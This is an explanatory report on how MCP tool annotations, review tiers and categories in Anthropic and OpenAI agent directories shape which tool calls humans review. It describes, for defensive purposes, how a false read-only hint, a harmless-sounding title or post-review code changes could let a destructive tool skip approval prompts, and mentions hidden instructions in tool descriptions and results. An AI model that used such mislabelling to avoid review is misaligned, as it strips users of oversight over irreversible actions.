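# How tool labels in agent marketplaces affect which actions a human reviews

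## Tools, labels and the two points at which a human can review them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the conversation, such as a calendar, a database or a folder of files. Outside developers write many of these tools and publish them in online marketplaces, like phone apps. Labels on the listings show the tool's subject (such as finance or productivity), how closely the marketplace has examined the listing, and what the tool does, for example that it only reads data.

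A person can check a tool when a marketplace lists it and again when an agent is about to use it. Nobody has time to check everything at either point, so labels are an obvious way to choose what to check. How much they affect that choice depends on who writes them and how the marketplace or the assistant uses them.

### A notes server, and how a call reaches it

Most of these marketplaces use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools. David Soria Parra proposed it in the summer of 2024 and built it with Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, released it that November. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP software development kits rose from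 about 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides tool use between two programs, a host and a server. The host is the application the user works in. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The server, which often comes from a third party, offers the tools and carries out the calls. MCP documents also use the term "client" for the component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. In MCP's architecture, the host keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the information it needs, and is responsible for enforcing consent.

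Take a small notes server with three tools. The tool list_notes returns the titles of a user's notes, create_note adds a note, and delete_note removes one for good. When the host connects, it sends the server a request named tools/list, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The definition of delete_note might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete one note",
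  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The host places these definitions where the model can read them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear out everything about a flat they have left. The model calls list_notes, finds four matching titles, and proposes delete_note with the identifier of the first. The host sends the server a tools/call request with that identifier, the server deletes the note, and the result goes back to the model, which moves on to the next title. The host can hold back any call to the notes server, because the model only proposes calls and the host has to forward them.

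The "annotations" line is a label, and nothing makes it match the code behind the tool. If the developer had written "readOnlyHint": true, the server would still delete the note.

### Who writes which label

The notes server could carry all three kinds of label at once.

| Kind of label | On the notes server | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject category | Productivity | Usually the keeper of the catalogue | The whole listing |
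| Review tier | Community | The marketplace, after its checks | The whole listing |
| Behaviour label | Destructive (on delete_note) | The server's developer | One tool |

Subject categories help people find servers. The catalogue MCP Servers uses headings such as Productivity, Database, Finance and Communication. Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*, a small, manually maintained list of 95 entries, has a group called "Productivity & Notes". A server that can only list notes and a server that can erase all of them would both go in that group.

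The review tier records how much scrutiny a listing has had. Anthropic runs a directory of servers, which it calls connectors, and checks submissions before listing them. A Community connector has passed automated checks. Anthropic has also reviewed a Verified connector in depth. It says the label reflects the amount of review, not how the connector works. Other marketplaces base the same label on different evidence. Stacklok's ToolHive catalogue separates "Verified" from "Experimental/Community" entries partly by minimum numbers of stars and maintainers. Its Verified label therefore depends partly on popularity, and a user who assumes the word means the same in both catalogues will misread it.

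Behaviour labels usually come from the developer. In MCP, they take the form of annotations, which are true-or-false hints that a server attaches to its own tools. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and whichever of the read-only and destructive hints applies, but the developer still fills them in. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools, requires host software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Third parties sometimes write behaviour labels too. Brethof AI gives each entry a single tag, "read-only" or "mutating", so a "mutating" tag on a notes server would also apply to its list_notes tool, which changes nothing.

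Of the three labels, only the annotation can differ between delete_note and list_notes, so a host can't use "Productivity" or "Community" to stop the deletion while letting the listing through.

### Where an audit falls and where a prompt falls

An audit is the marketplace's examination of a listing, by people or software, before or after publication. An approval prompt is an on-screen request that blocks one tool call until the user allows or refuses it. For delete_note, the two happen far apart in time.

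The developer will probably start with a registry, an open index in which almost anyone can list a server. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the official registry as a preview in September 2025. Its code is open source so that others can build compatible registries on top of it. Its operators check that publishers have a right to the names they use, but leave code scanning to others. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

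A reviewer could not audit delete_note from the registry's records, because the tool does not appear there. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the official registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the record format has no place for them. A record holds a name, the location of the server or its package, and a description of at most 100 characters. The host first receives the annotation on delete_note when the server answers the tools/list request.

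Next the developer submits the server to a directory. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it as Community by default. It may then automatically move listings that its systems flag as highly useful to Claude users into Verified review, where reviewers run a functional test of each tool. So delete_note can enter the directory and stay there without anyone at Anthropic having tried it. On this description, a connector's usefulness determines whether it gets human review, and a destructive hint on one of its tools has no stated role.

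Then a user connects the server. If it is a Community connector, Claude reminds the user that nobody has reviewed it in depth. The user can also bypass the directory and add the server by its web address as a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed at all.

The approval prompt comes last, between the model's proposal and the host's tools/call request. It may be the first time that anyone other than the developer looks at what delete_note does. One principle in the Model Context Protocol specification is that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words binding force only in capitals. The protocol's page about tools says that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. The specification also says that the protocol cannot enforce such principles. Whether a prompt appears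 therefore depends on whoever builds the host and on any settings they leave to the user.

An auditor can run delete_note on a test account, compare its effect with its annotation and catch a false label, but can't know which note an agent will pick six months later. A good prompt shows the user which note is about to be deleted, but not the code that will run.

The server can also change between the two moments. The specification allows its list of tools to change. The machine that answers the calls can change too, and an audit of the old machine is poor evidence about the new one. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had redirected their remote address to a different host machine while keeping the same registry name.

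### What it takes for a label to decide

A label determines whether a person reviews an action if changing only the label changes whether the review happens. For delete_note, the test would be to switch the annotation from destructive to read-only while keeping the code, the developer, the user's request and the host's settings the same. If the prompt disappears, the label determined the review, although the tool deletes the note in either case.

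A tool's annotations affect human review only if the host's approval rule uses them. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers described the most common use of annotations: a host might approve a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and ask for confirmation before a destructive one. Changing the annotation has no effect in a host that asks before every call, or in one whose user has turned off all prompts.

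A label is easily mistaken for the cause of a review when it is only correlated with the cause. Verified connectors have had more human attention than Community ones, but they were audited before they received the label. The label can influence only what happens later, such as the reminder before a user connects. In other cases, the cause is harder to identify. Suppose a directory's auditors spend twice as long on finance servers as on notes servers. They may be going by the category, or they may have noticed that the tools move money, in which case they would spend just as long on a payments server filed under Productivity. Only a comparison of two listings that are identical apart from the label could show whether the label makes a difference.

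Whether a read-only label affects the decision to call a tool can depend on the tool's name. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising in tool results, provides an example, though software made the decision instead of a person. The researchers wanted to call thousands of strangers' tools without damaging anything. Their program treated a tool as read-only if its annotation marked it so or, where there was no such annotation, if its name contained a reading verb. It excluded all other tools. A tool called list_notes would presumably have qualified by name, so adding the read-only hint would have changed nothing. An unannotated tool called notes_overview would have been excluded, but with the hint the program would have called it, provided it met the study's other conditions.

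### The size of the market

The amount of work that labels are meant to save depends on the number of tools, and counts of those tools go out of date within weeks. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reported 3,510 active servers in the official registry at the end of April. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. By 24 October the registry held 49,562 records, one for the latest version of each entry, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The newest count is from an aggregator, AgentMarketIndex, whose *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listings on 5 December, nearly all from the official registry. These sources count slightly differently (some leave out inactive entries), so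 the growth rate between any two of them is approximate, but the registry almost certainly more than tripled between late August and early December.

The registry also covers only some of the available tools. Pouryousef and colleagues searched 41 registries and directories in November 2026, along with package indexes, web certificates and public configuration files, and found 101,363 servers that answered without a password. Those servers offered 1,179,788 tools, about twelve for each server that had any. At one minute per tool, one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need almost ten years to review them all. Another 159,724 server addresses in the census required a login.

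An auditor's task is smaller than this suggests, because many listings are dead and use is concentrated in a few. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials, and only 48.8% completed the opening exchange. By AgentMarketIndex's figures, ten listings account for roughly 65% of all measured installs, so a marketplace could cover most measured installs by carefully examining a few hundred popular servers. However, more than two thirds of the listings have no measurable install count, and downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool.

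Approval prompts have no such shortcut, because their number grows with calls, not listings. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that the volume of MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August was 98 times its January level. If ChatGPT had asked for approval before every call, its users together would have faced 98 times as many prompts in August as in January.

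## What the behaviour labels say and what silence means

One of the simplest behaviour labels is older than MCP's annotations. OpenAI lets people build custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT, and connect them to outside services through "actions". The builder supplies an OpenAPI document, a standard file that lists the operations a web service offers. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a flag, x-openai-isConsequential, that the builder can add to each operation. If the flag is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every run and never shows an "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button, which the user can press to stop later prompts for that operation. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking a hotel room and paying for it.

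When the builder leaves the flag out, ChatGPT goes by the HTTP method, the verb at the start of every web request. By convention, GET retrieves something, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE create, change or remove it. ChatGPT treats the missing flag as false for GET and true for every other method. If the notes server were a GPT action, listing notes with GET would bring up the button and deleting one with DELETE would not. But developers don't have to follow the convention, and an unflagged GET operation that deleted notes would get the button too.

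Microsoft uses the same flag, with the same defaults, for API plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It advises developers to set the flag to true for any action with side effects in the outside system. Yet its example of an action with the flag set to false is POST /reminders, which creates a reminder. Developers can also write the confirmation prompt, so they influence both whether the user can switch it off and what the user reads before deciding.

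### Four hints and their defaults

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the HTTP method doesn't show whether a tool reads a note or deletes one, because the host sends the same tools/call request for both. The server has to supply that information. The March 2025 revision of the specification added optional annotations for this purpose, consisting of a display title and four true-or-false hints. The MCP schema, which formally describes the protocol's messages, defines the hints.

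| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates (if false, it only adds things) | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true |

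The July 2026 revision of the protocol was a large redesign, but it kept the hints. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the annotations in that revision.

The destructive and idempotent hints have a meaning only when readOnlyHint is false. The read-only and destructive hints therefore sort tools into three classes, and the notes server has one of each: list_notes is read-only, create_note is additive and delete_note is destructive. The idempotent hint covers whether repeating a call has any further effect. Deleting the same note twice does no more than deleting it once, so delete_note is idempotent, but create_note is not, because two identical calls leave two notes. A host can use this hint to decide whether it can safely retry after a failed connection, though an idempotent tool can still do a lot of damage on the first call.

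Two of the defaults are false and two are true, but each is the more cautious assumption. A host that follows them treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, may do further harm if repeated and may interact with external systems. If missing annotations meant "safe", a developer could avoid prompts by leaving them out, and every server written before March 2025 would have counted as harmless. Under the actual defaults, forgetting to annotate list_notes leads to a needless prompt, whereas under the opposite defaults, forgetting to annotate delete_note could let an agent delete a note without the user's review.

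The defaults also apply when a developer sets only some of a tool's hints. If the developer of create_note writes only "readOnlyHint": false, the tool counts as destructive, because destructiveHint defaults to true. To have it treated as additive, the developer must also write "destructiveHint": false. A list_notes tool with only the read-only hint still counts as open-world.

In March 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol explained that they had kept annotations optional to make servers easy to publish. As a result, many servers had none. Hosts also varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. If a host ignores the defaults, its developer decides how it treats a tool with no annotations.

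Directories can limit which labels developers may omit. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for its ChatGPT Directory, require an explicit true or false for the read-only, destructive and open-world hints on every tool. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers also marks these three as required and idempotentHint as optional, although its sample tool list_saved_recipes sets only the read-only hint. Anthropic requires a title and the applicable read-only or destructive hint, so developers can omit openWorldHint.

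### What use is a hint from a server that may lie?

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal for annotations. During its review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title and especially those about what a tool does.

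As a compromise, the specification treats annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. This leaves each client to decide, based on what it knows about the server, how much weight to give a hint. A note in the schema is closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A host that follows them already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, so labelling delete_note as destructive changes nothing. A label can change the host's behaviour only if it marks the tool as read-only, additive, safe to repeat or closed-world. A dishonest developer would choose those same values, so the host can't rely on them when it doesn't trust the server.

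The hints are useful when the host has another reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote the annotations and can correct a wrong one. A host can also combine hints with other evidence, so that one false hint doesn't decide the outcome. However, the maintainers reported in March 2026 that most clients trusted any server the user had installed and made no further distinctions, even if the user knew nothing about its developer. The compromise then gives users little protection, because it mainly covers servers they haven't installed, which can't act for them anyway.

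Hosmer's inclusion of the title seems reasonable, because a user may have little else to go on when deciding whether to approve a call. If the developer gave delete_note the title "Tidy up notes", a host that put titles in its prompts would show the user a prompt that sounds harmless. The maintainers later took a milder view, that the worst an untrusted server could do with a title was to give the user a bad display name.

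OpenAI's older flag also limits the damage a false label can do. If a builder falsely marks an action as inconsequential, the prompt includes an "always allow" button, but the user still has to press it. A false read-only hint can do more damage, because a host that trusts it may skip even the first prompt.

### What counts as reading, and what counts as destroying

An honest developer can still choose the wrong value, because the companies that use the hints define them differently. Even the meaning of "read-only" is unclear. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a tool is not read-only if it saves a file, starts a job that keeps state, queues work or sends a message. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also excludes tools that write logs. Most web services log the requests they receive, so a literal reading would leave very few read-only tools. OpenAI presumably means only logs that the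 tool exists to write, but it doesn't state this on the page.

Developers have encountered this borderline case in practice. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Hyunje_kim described a tool that created a temporary session on the company's own server. The developer had marked it read-only and, after a rejection, concluded that this was probably the mistake. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario described a similar tool that created or retrieved a checkout link or session without placing an order. A respondent who signed as Mark G. advised marking it read-only, saying it created and changed no data. The two tools are hard to distinguish on this point because both may create a new session.

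The definitions of "destructive" differ more. MCP contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, so the label depends on whether the tool removes or replaces something. OpenAI's guidelines also cover irreversible effects, and their examples are deletion, overwriting, cancellation, revoking access, and sends or transactions that the user can't reverse. Being able to undo an action isn't enough alone to justify a value of false. OpenAI's *Reference* defines the hint more narrowly, as declaring that a tool may delete or overwrite user data. Anthropic's checklist for connector developers applies the hint to tools that "modify or delete data".

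The wordings agree about rewriting an existing note, but not about adding a note or sending an email.

| Rule book | Rewriting a note | Adding a note | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol, schema | Destructive | Not destructive | Probably not destructive |
| OpenAI, guidelines | Destructive | Not destructive | Destructive if irreversible |
| OpenAI, reference | Destructive | Not destructive | Not destructive |
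| Anthropic, checklist | Destructive | Unclear | Unclear |

Developers also paraphrase the labels themselves. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for a sales platform's MCP server, cites the MCP specification but explains destructiveHint as "may modify or destroy data", which is closer to Anthropic's wording. It also classes tools that use a language model, such as prepare_for_meeting, as non-idempotent because they produce new results each time. MCP defines idempotence by a tool's effect on its environment, so a tool that writes a different briefing on every call but changes nothing else would count as idempotent.

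### A calendar invitation under three rule books

A tool called schedule_meeting, for example, takes a title, a time and a list of guests, adds an event to the user's calendar and emails an invitation to each guest. It is not read-only under any of the rule books, but it is harder to decide how to set destructiveHint.

Under MCP's definition, the natural value is false, because the tool adds an event to a calendar and a message to each guest's inbox and removes nothing. The schema doesn't define "environment", so whether that includes the guests' inboxes is unclear, but the emails are additions even if it does. The distinction between destructive and additive doesn't capture the fact that a guest may read an invitation the user never meant to send.

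OpenAI's guidelines suggest setting the destructive hint to true for schedule_meeting, because the user can delete the event and send a cancellation but can't call back the first email. The phrase "irreversible sends" leaves a little room to argue that cancelling a meeting reverses the invitation, though the rule about undoing actions weighs against this. OpenAI's review requirements also apply the hint to a tool that can cause an irreversible outcome only in some modes, through default parameters or as an indirect side effect. So schedule_meeting would need the hint even if emailing guests were optional and off by default, or if the calendar service sent the invitations by itself. Yet a developer using only OpenAI's *Reference* would set the value to false, because the tool deletes and overwrites nothing.

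Anthropic's checklist is the hardest to apply to schedule_meeting. Adding an event modifies the calendar but not any existing event. Elsewhere the checklist recommends separate tools for creating, updating and deleting, which suggests Anthropic sees creating as different from modifying. The checklist doesn't mention sending messages in this context. A developer could reasonably conclude that neither the read-only nor the destructive hint applies, and leave both out. A host that follows the protocol's defaults would then treat schedule_meeting as destructive. If the developer wrote "destructiveHint": false instead, the host would treat it as additive. The checklist gives no reason to prefer setting the hint to false over leaving it out, or the reverse.

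The developer may want to list the server in both companies' directories. Since July 2026 a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so a single server has to give both hosts the same value. True is the safer choice, because it satisfies OpenAI's guidelines and Anthropic's wording doesn't clearly rule it out. The drawback is that scheduling a meeting then carries the same label as erasing a calendar.

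Splitting the tool gives a more precise result. A create_event tool that takes no guests is additive under both MCP's and OpenAI's definitions, and a separate send_invitations tool can carry the destructive hint. The user then reviews the step that reaches other people, and a host can run the private step without review. But the agent needs two calls instead of one, and the split works only if the calendar service lets the developer add an event without notifying anyone.

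### Is a private account an open world?

The schema gives two clear examples for openWorldHint. A web search tool works in an open world, and a memory tool does not. Many servers fall in between, such as those that give access to a user's private account in a project tracker or a cloud-based notes app. The account is closed to outsiders, but it is on a company's machines rather than the user's computer. MCP's maintainers have acknowledged that "external" could mean anything beyond the local machine or beyond a corporate network, depending on where the server runs.

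Outreach interprets openWorldHint broadly, setting it to true on all its tools because they reach Outreach's own backend and none works in a closed local environment. One version of OpenAI's guidelines is similarly broad, requiring the hint for tools that interact with external systems or accounts. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are narrower. A tool confined to a private account, workspace or catalogue may set the hint to false even if another company hosts the service, and a network connection alone doesn't determine the value. An example in OpenAI's instructions for building a server follows this narrower rule, setting openWorldHint to false on a list_projects tool for a user's workspace.

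Developers who sought help on OpenAI's forum got conflicting answers. Mark G. told ManuelDario to set the open-world hint to true for anything outside the local sandbox, including any external API. ManuelDario, whose app OpenAI had rejected five times, had already set it to true for every tool. In a thread started by Hyunje_kim, a respondent who appeared to work on the review process conceded that the hint "isn't super well-defined" and suggested judging a tool by whether anyone other than the current user can see its effects. Sending a Slack message would count as open-world, but updating the user's own daily digest would not. A web search would also be closed-world by that test, since nobody else sees its effects. Yet both MCP and OpenAI use web search as a standard example of an open-world tool.

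The disagreement comes partly from using one hint, openWorldHint, for two risks. The tool may send something to other people, which is a reason to ask the user before the call. It may also bring in text from strangers, which may contain instructions meant to mislead the model. MCP's maintainers put more weight on the second risk, and they describe openWorldHint as the only hint that matters as much after the call as before it.

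A single openWorldHint value can't show both whether a tool stays within the user's account and whether its results may contain untrusted content. For example, a tool that only reads the user's private mailbox stays within one account, so OpenAI's narrower rule allows the hint to be false. But anyone who knows the address can put text into that account. A host that relied on the hint to decide which results to treat with suspicion would accept a stranger's email as closed-world data. The maintainers advise treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content, which helps only if the developer of the mailbox tool considers the mailbox external.

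## What directories check before and after they list a tool

After choosing the hints for the notes server, the developer submits the server to a directory. Anthropic and OpenAI both check that the hints are present, and OpenAI rejects hints that don't match what a tool does. But neither company has published a rule that requires human review of a listing because of its subject category or because it includes a destructive tool. Most of the published reasons for a closer look concern other things, such as how useful a connector is or whether it embeds web pages.

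### A submission to Anthropic

According to Anthropic's submission guide, the developer first enters the server's address in Anthropic's online portal. The portal fetches the server's tools and groups them into read-only and write tools according to their annotations. It flags any tool that lacks a title or a hint, and the developer has to fix these on the server before continuing. The developer then picks one to five subject categories, states whether the connector reads data, writes data or both, and declares whether it handles personal health data or sponsored content. Near the end, the developer confirms that they have run every tool and accepts seven policy statements, one of them about financial transactions.

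Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing. Suppose the developer had replaced the three notes tools with a single notes_request tool that accepts any HTTP method. The agent could use it to list notes with GET or erase one with DELETE, but the tool could carry only one set of hints. A read-only hint would be false because the tool can erase notes, and a destructive hint would be misleading whenever the agent only wanted a list. The developer has to provide a read-only tool and at least one write tool, even if the combined tool's description explains the difference.

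Other rules cover the tool descriptions that Claude reads. A description must match what the tool actually does, and it must not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to call software the user didn't ask for.

After submission, software scans the server for compliance with Anthropic's policies, and a server that passes normally enters the directory as a Community connector. Anthropic doesn't explain how the scan handles a false hint. If delete_note had a read-only hint and the description "Permanently delete one note", software could easily spot the contradiction. If the developer had instead described it only as a tool that tidies up notes, someone would probably have to run it to find out that the hint was false.

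During Verified review, a reviewer emails the developer to ask for test access and tries each tool, so a reviewer who ran delete_note would see a note disappear. But Anthropic describes this as testing for quality and compatibility, and warns that verification is not a security audit.

Anthropic's software selects listings for Verified review by their usefulness, and developers can't apply. This is practical because a faulty tool in a popular connector can harm more people, but a connector may gain many users before anyone tests it. Anthropic hasn't published how it measures usefulness. Its dashboard shows developers a rank based on how many Claude accounts contacted their server in the past 30 days, but Anthropic doesn't link that rank to verification.

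The Verified label has little effect on what a connector can do. Anthropic tells developers that their tools run the same way under the Verified and Community labels, so a delete_note tool can erase the same notes under either. The label does affect how the directory displays the connector. For MCP Apps, which are servers that show an interactive interface inside Claude, only Verified listings can use the app's embedded websites and entry points.

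If a service's customers connect to it at different addresses, Anthropic publishes its listing only after it has the Verified label, which requires a closer review. A notes company that gave each customer a separate server address would therefore need that review even if its tools could only read notes, while a company with one address for everyone could skip it even for a tool that deletes notes. Anthropic says a person also reviews some submissions, but it doesn't say which ones, so it may have other criteria that it hasn't published.

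Missing annotations used to account for 30% of rejections, according to an undated Anthropic FAQ that was online by April 2026. The FAQ describes an earlier process in which developers submitted tools through a web form. The figure doesn't include false annotations, and Anthropic didn't report how many submissions it had rejected. The share is probably lower now that the portal flags missing annotations before submission. The FAQ's example may have added to the problem, because it puts readOnlyHint directly on the tool, but MCP hosts look for it inside the annotations object. A developer who copied the example exactly would have submitted a tool with no valid annotation.

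### A submission to OpenAI

OpenAI lists servers as parts of plugins, which can also contain written instructions for the agent. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer first verifies an identity, uploads the plugin as a ZIP file, and proves control of the server's domain by placing a code on it. OpenAI then scans the server's tools and copies each tool's name, description, input and output formats, and annotations into a draft. The developer must fix some errors before submitting the plugin but can leave other automated findings for the review team to consider.

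A missing hint is one of the errors that block submission. In *MCP submission blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer couldn't get past an error saying that every tool must have its read-only, open-world and destructive hints set to true or false. The developer reported having set all three, so the check may have been faulty. In Hyunje_kim's thread, the respondent who appeared to work on reviews said the team wanted to turn most rejections into form errors like this one. Developers would then learn about a missing hint immediately instead of waiting for a reviewer. Hyunje_kim had waited since about December to learn of a problem with a tool's annotations.

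OpenAI has also required developers to justify their hints in writing. The rejection Hyunje_kim received asked for a clear justification based on the tool's actual behaviour. OpenAI's review requirements for servers still describe these justifications and explain that they can't override a hint. If a tool's readOnlyHint is false, calling it "functionally read-only" doesn't change how OpenAI treats it. But OpenAI's plugin guidelines state that justifications are no longer required. A developer can instead explain a hint in an appeal if the automated review flags it. The notes server's developer would have written nine justifications under the old rule, three for each tool, but would now explain only the hints in dispute.

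To let the review team test the plugin, the developer also supplies a test account, a video, five tasks the plugin should carry out and three it should not. OpenAI's sample submission is for a notes plugin that can search and read notes. The plugin should be able to find notes about a launch, but it should not carry out requests to delete all notes or transfer $100. Such tests can show whether the plugin does what its developer promises, but they are less likely to reveal an unwanted side effect because the developer chooses the tasks.

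It is unclear how much of this work people do. OpenAI reserves the right to use "automated scans or manual reviews", which doesn't guarantee that a person tries every plugin. Its common reasons for rejection include hints that don't appear to match a tool's behaviour, failed test cases and login details that don't work. In an earlier version of its guidelines, OpenAI called incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection", but it gives no percentage to compare with Anthropic's.

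OpenAI has its own rule against tools that combine several operations under one label. Under its guidelines, a developer can't offer a general tool that looks up and runs operations that reviewers haven't seen separately. Every operation the model can call needs its own description and annotations.

As at Anthropic, a technical feature can lead to closer review at OpenAI. Developers who embed web pages in a plugin's interface must justify each one in writing, and OpenAI warns that embedding them may lead to additional review or escalation. The guidelines contain no such warning about destructive hints, so a notes plugin could get more attention for displaying an embedded editor than for erasing notes.

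### Excluding a subject and mislabelling a tool

Directories exclude some tools because of what they do or sell. Anthropic refuses software that transfers money or other financial assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic agrees otherwise in writing. It also refuses advertising and most AI generation of images, video and audio, with an exception for design work such as slides and diagrams. OpenAI bans money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades. It allows plugins to sell only physical goods, and it bans many goods, including weapons and prescription drugs.

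These bans depend on what the software does, not on the category its developer selects. Anthropic's rule against transfers would bar a server that sends payments even if it were listed under Productivity, but would not bar a Finance server that only reads account balances. A false category might make a banned server harder to notice, but neither company says it uses the category to decide how closely to review a server.

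A ban also doesn't stop people from using the tool, because a Claude user can still add the payments server as a custom connector. The ban keeps a high-risk tool away from people who browse the directory's listings, but anyone who adds it this way gets it without an audit.

Anthropic's portal requires every developer to declare whether their connector handles health data, which is the closest the portal comes to labeling connectors by subject. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if a developer answers yes. OpenAI forbids plugins from collecting protected health information.

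Both directories require a behaviour label, and a missing hint can stop a submission. A correct destructive hint on delete_note has no published effect on who reviews the listing, but a false hint may affect this. If OpenAI's software detects that a supposedly read-only tool deletes notes, the developer can correct the hint or appeal to the review team. An appeal brings people into a decision that software would otherwise have made. The false hint contributes to this only because other evidence contradicts it.

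So both companies check the hints mainly for completeness and accuracy, and don't use them to choose which tools to examine. This is sensible because if every destructive hint brought a slow human review, developers would have an incentive to leave delete_note marked as harmless. A directory could avoid this problem by judging for itself what each tool does and assigning reviewers accordingly, but neither company describes such a system.

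### What the open registry leaves to others

The official MCP registry checks much less. Publishers prove they control a name through a GitHub account or a web domain, for example, and the registry limits the length and format of text fields. Its records have no place for annotations, so it can't check whether a tool has the right ones.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers leave servers listed even if they have bugs or known types of security weakness, because they expect other catalogues to apply stricter rules. When they do remove a server, they normally mark its record as deleted but leave the information readable. Each catalogue that copies the registry then has to decide whether to drop the server too. The maintainers rely partly on community members to report bad entries.

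Size helps explain why Anthropic's directory and the official registry check tools differently. Anthropic's directory had over 300 third-party connectors in June 2026, according to the company's *Observability for developers building connectors*. The official registry held almost 19,000 servers by late July, around sixty times as many.

Weak checks are also common outside the official registry. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six other public sources. Some of these sources only link to code on another site. If the owner of that code deletes or renames an account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and take over the listing. Other listings exposed their owners' access tokens in setup examples, which would let an attacker alter a harmless server. Using their own scanner on the sources that link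 elsewhere, Li and Gao found 833 servers with exploitable weaknesses and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. If a user connected one of these servers directly, no directory would have reviewed it before the approval prompt appeared.

### When the developer changes a listed server

A directory's checks apply to the server as it was on the day of the review. If the developer changes something later, what happens depends on the directory and on which part changed.

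| What the developer changes | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject category | The change waits for a reviewer | The developer uploads a new version for checks and review |
| Hint on delete_note | The developer updates the server without resubmitting | The old hint stays in use until the new one passes automated checks |
| New tool | The developer updates the server without resubmitting | The tool is unavailable until it passes automated checks |
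| Server code only | The developer updates the server without resubmitting | The change takes effect without a check |

Anthropic controls changes to a listing's category more strictly than changes to a tool's destructive or read-only hint. It holds an edited category until a reviewer approves it, as it does a new tagline or icon. But developers can change their tools by updating the server, according to Anthropic's guide for published listings. Switching delete_note from destructive to read-only therefore requires no new submission, even though Claude uses that hint when deciding whether to ask the user.

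The same applies to Verified connectors. Anthropic cautions that a Verified connector met its requirements at the time of review and that the connector's tools can change afterwards, so a connector with a checkmark could include a tool that no reviewer has tried. Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews but doesn't state how often they happen or whether they compare the current hints with the old ones. It is therefore hard to know how many such changes they would catch.

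OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares the tools' descriptions, input formats and annotations with the versions it has already approved. In OpenAI's example, a developer adds a create_note tool, lets a search tool accept a folder name and deletes an archive_note tool. After the next scan, archive_note disappears from the plugin, and create_note appears once it passes automated checks. If the change to the search tool fails its checks, users keep the old definition while the other changes go ahead. An incomplete check doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong.

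People normally review these updates only if the developer appeals. The review team then considers all the changes that OpenAI held back from that scan, and automatic updates stop until the team decides. OpenAI may also investigate a plugin after users report it.

The daily scan can't detect a change in the server's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition, but the program behind the tool runs on the developer's machines, and every call goes to the live version. If delete_note originally moved notes to a recycle bin for 30 days, the developer could make it erase them immediately without changing its definition, and the scan would find no difference. OpenAI tells developers that they don't need a new scan for a server-only change that keeps to the published definition. It asks them to keep the reviewers' test account working for later reviews, so it could repeat its tests, but it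 doesn't describe doing so on a schedule.

OpenAI's procedure catches one change that the registry allows, because a developer who moves a server to a different domain must submit a new plugin and go through review again. Kraishan counted 370 comparable moves in the registry, and the protocol does not notify installed clients when one happens.

### How quickly reviewed listings go out of date

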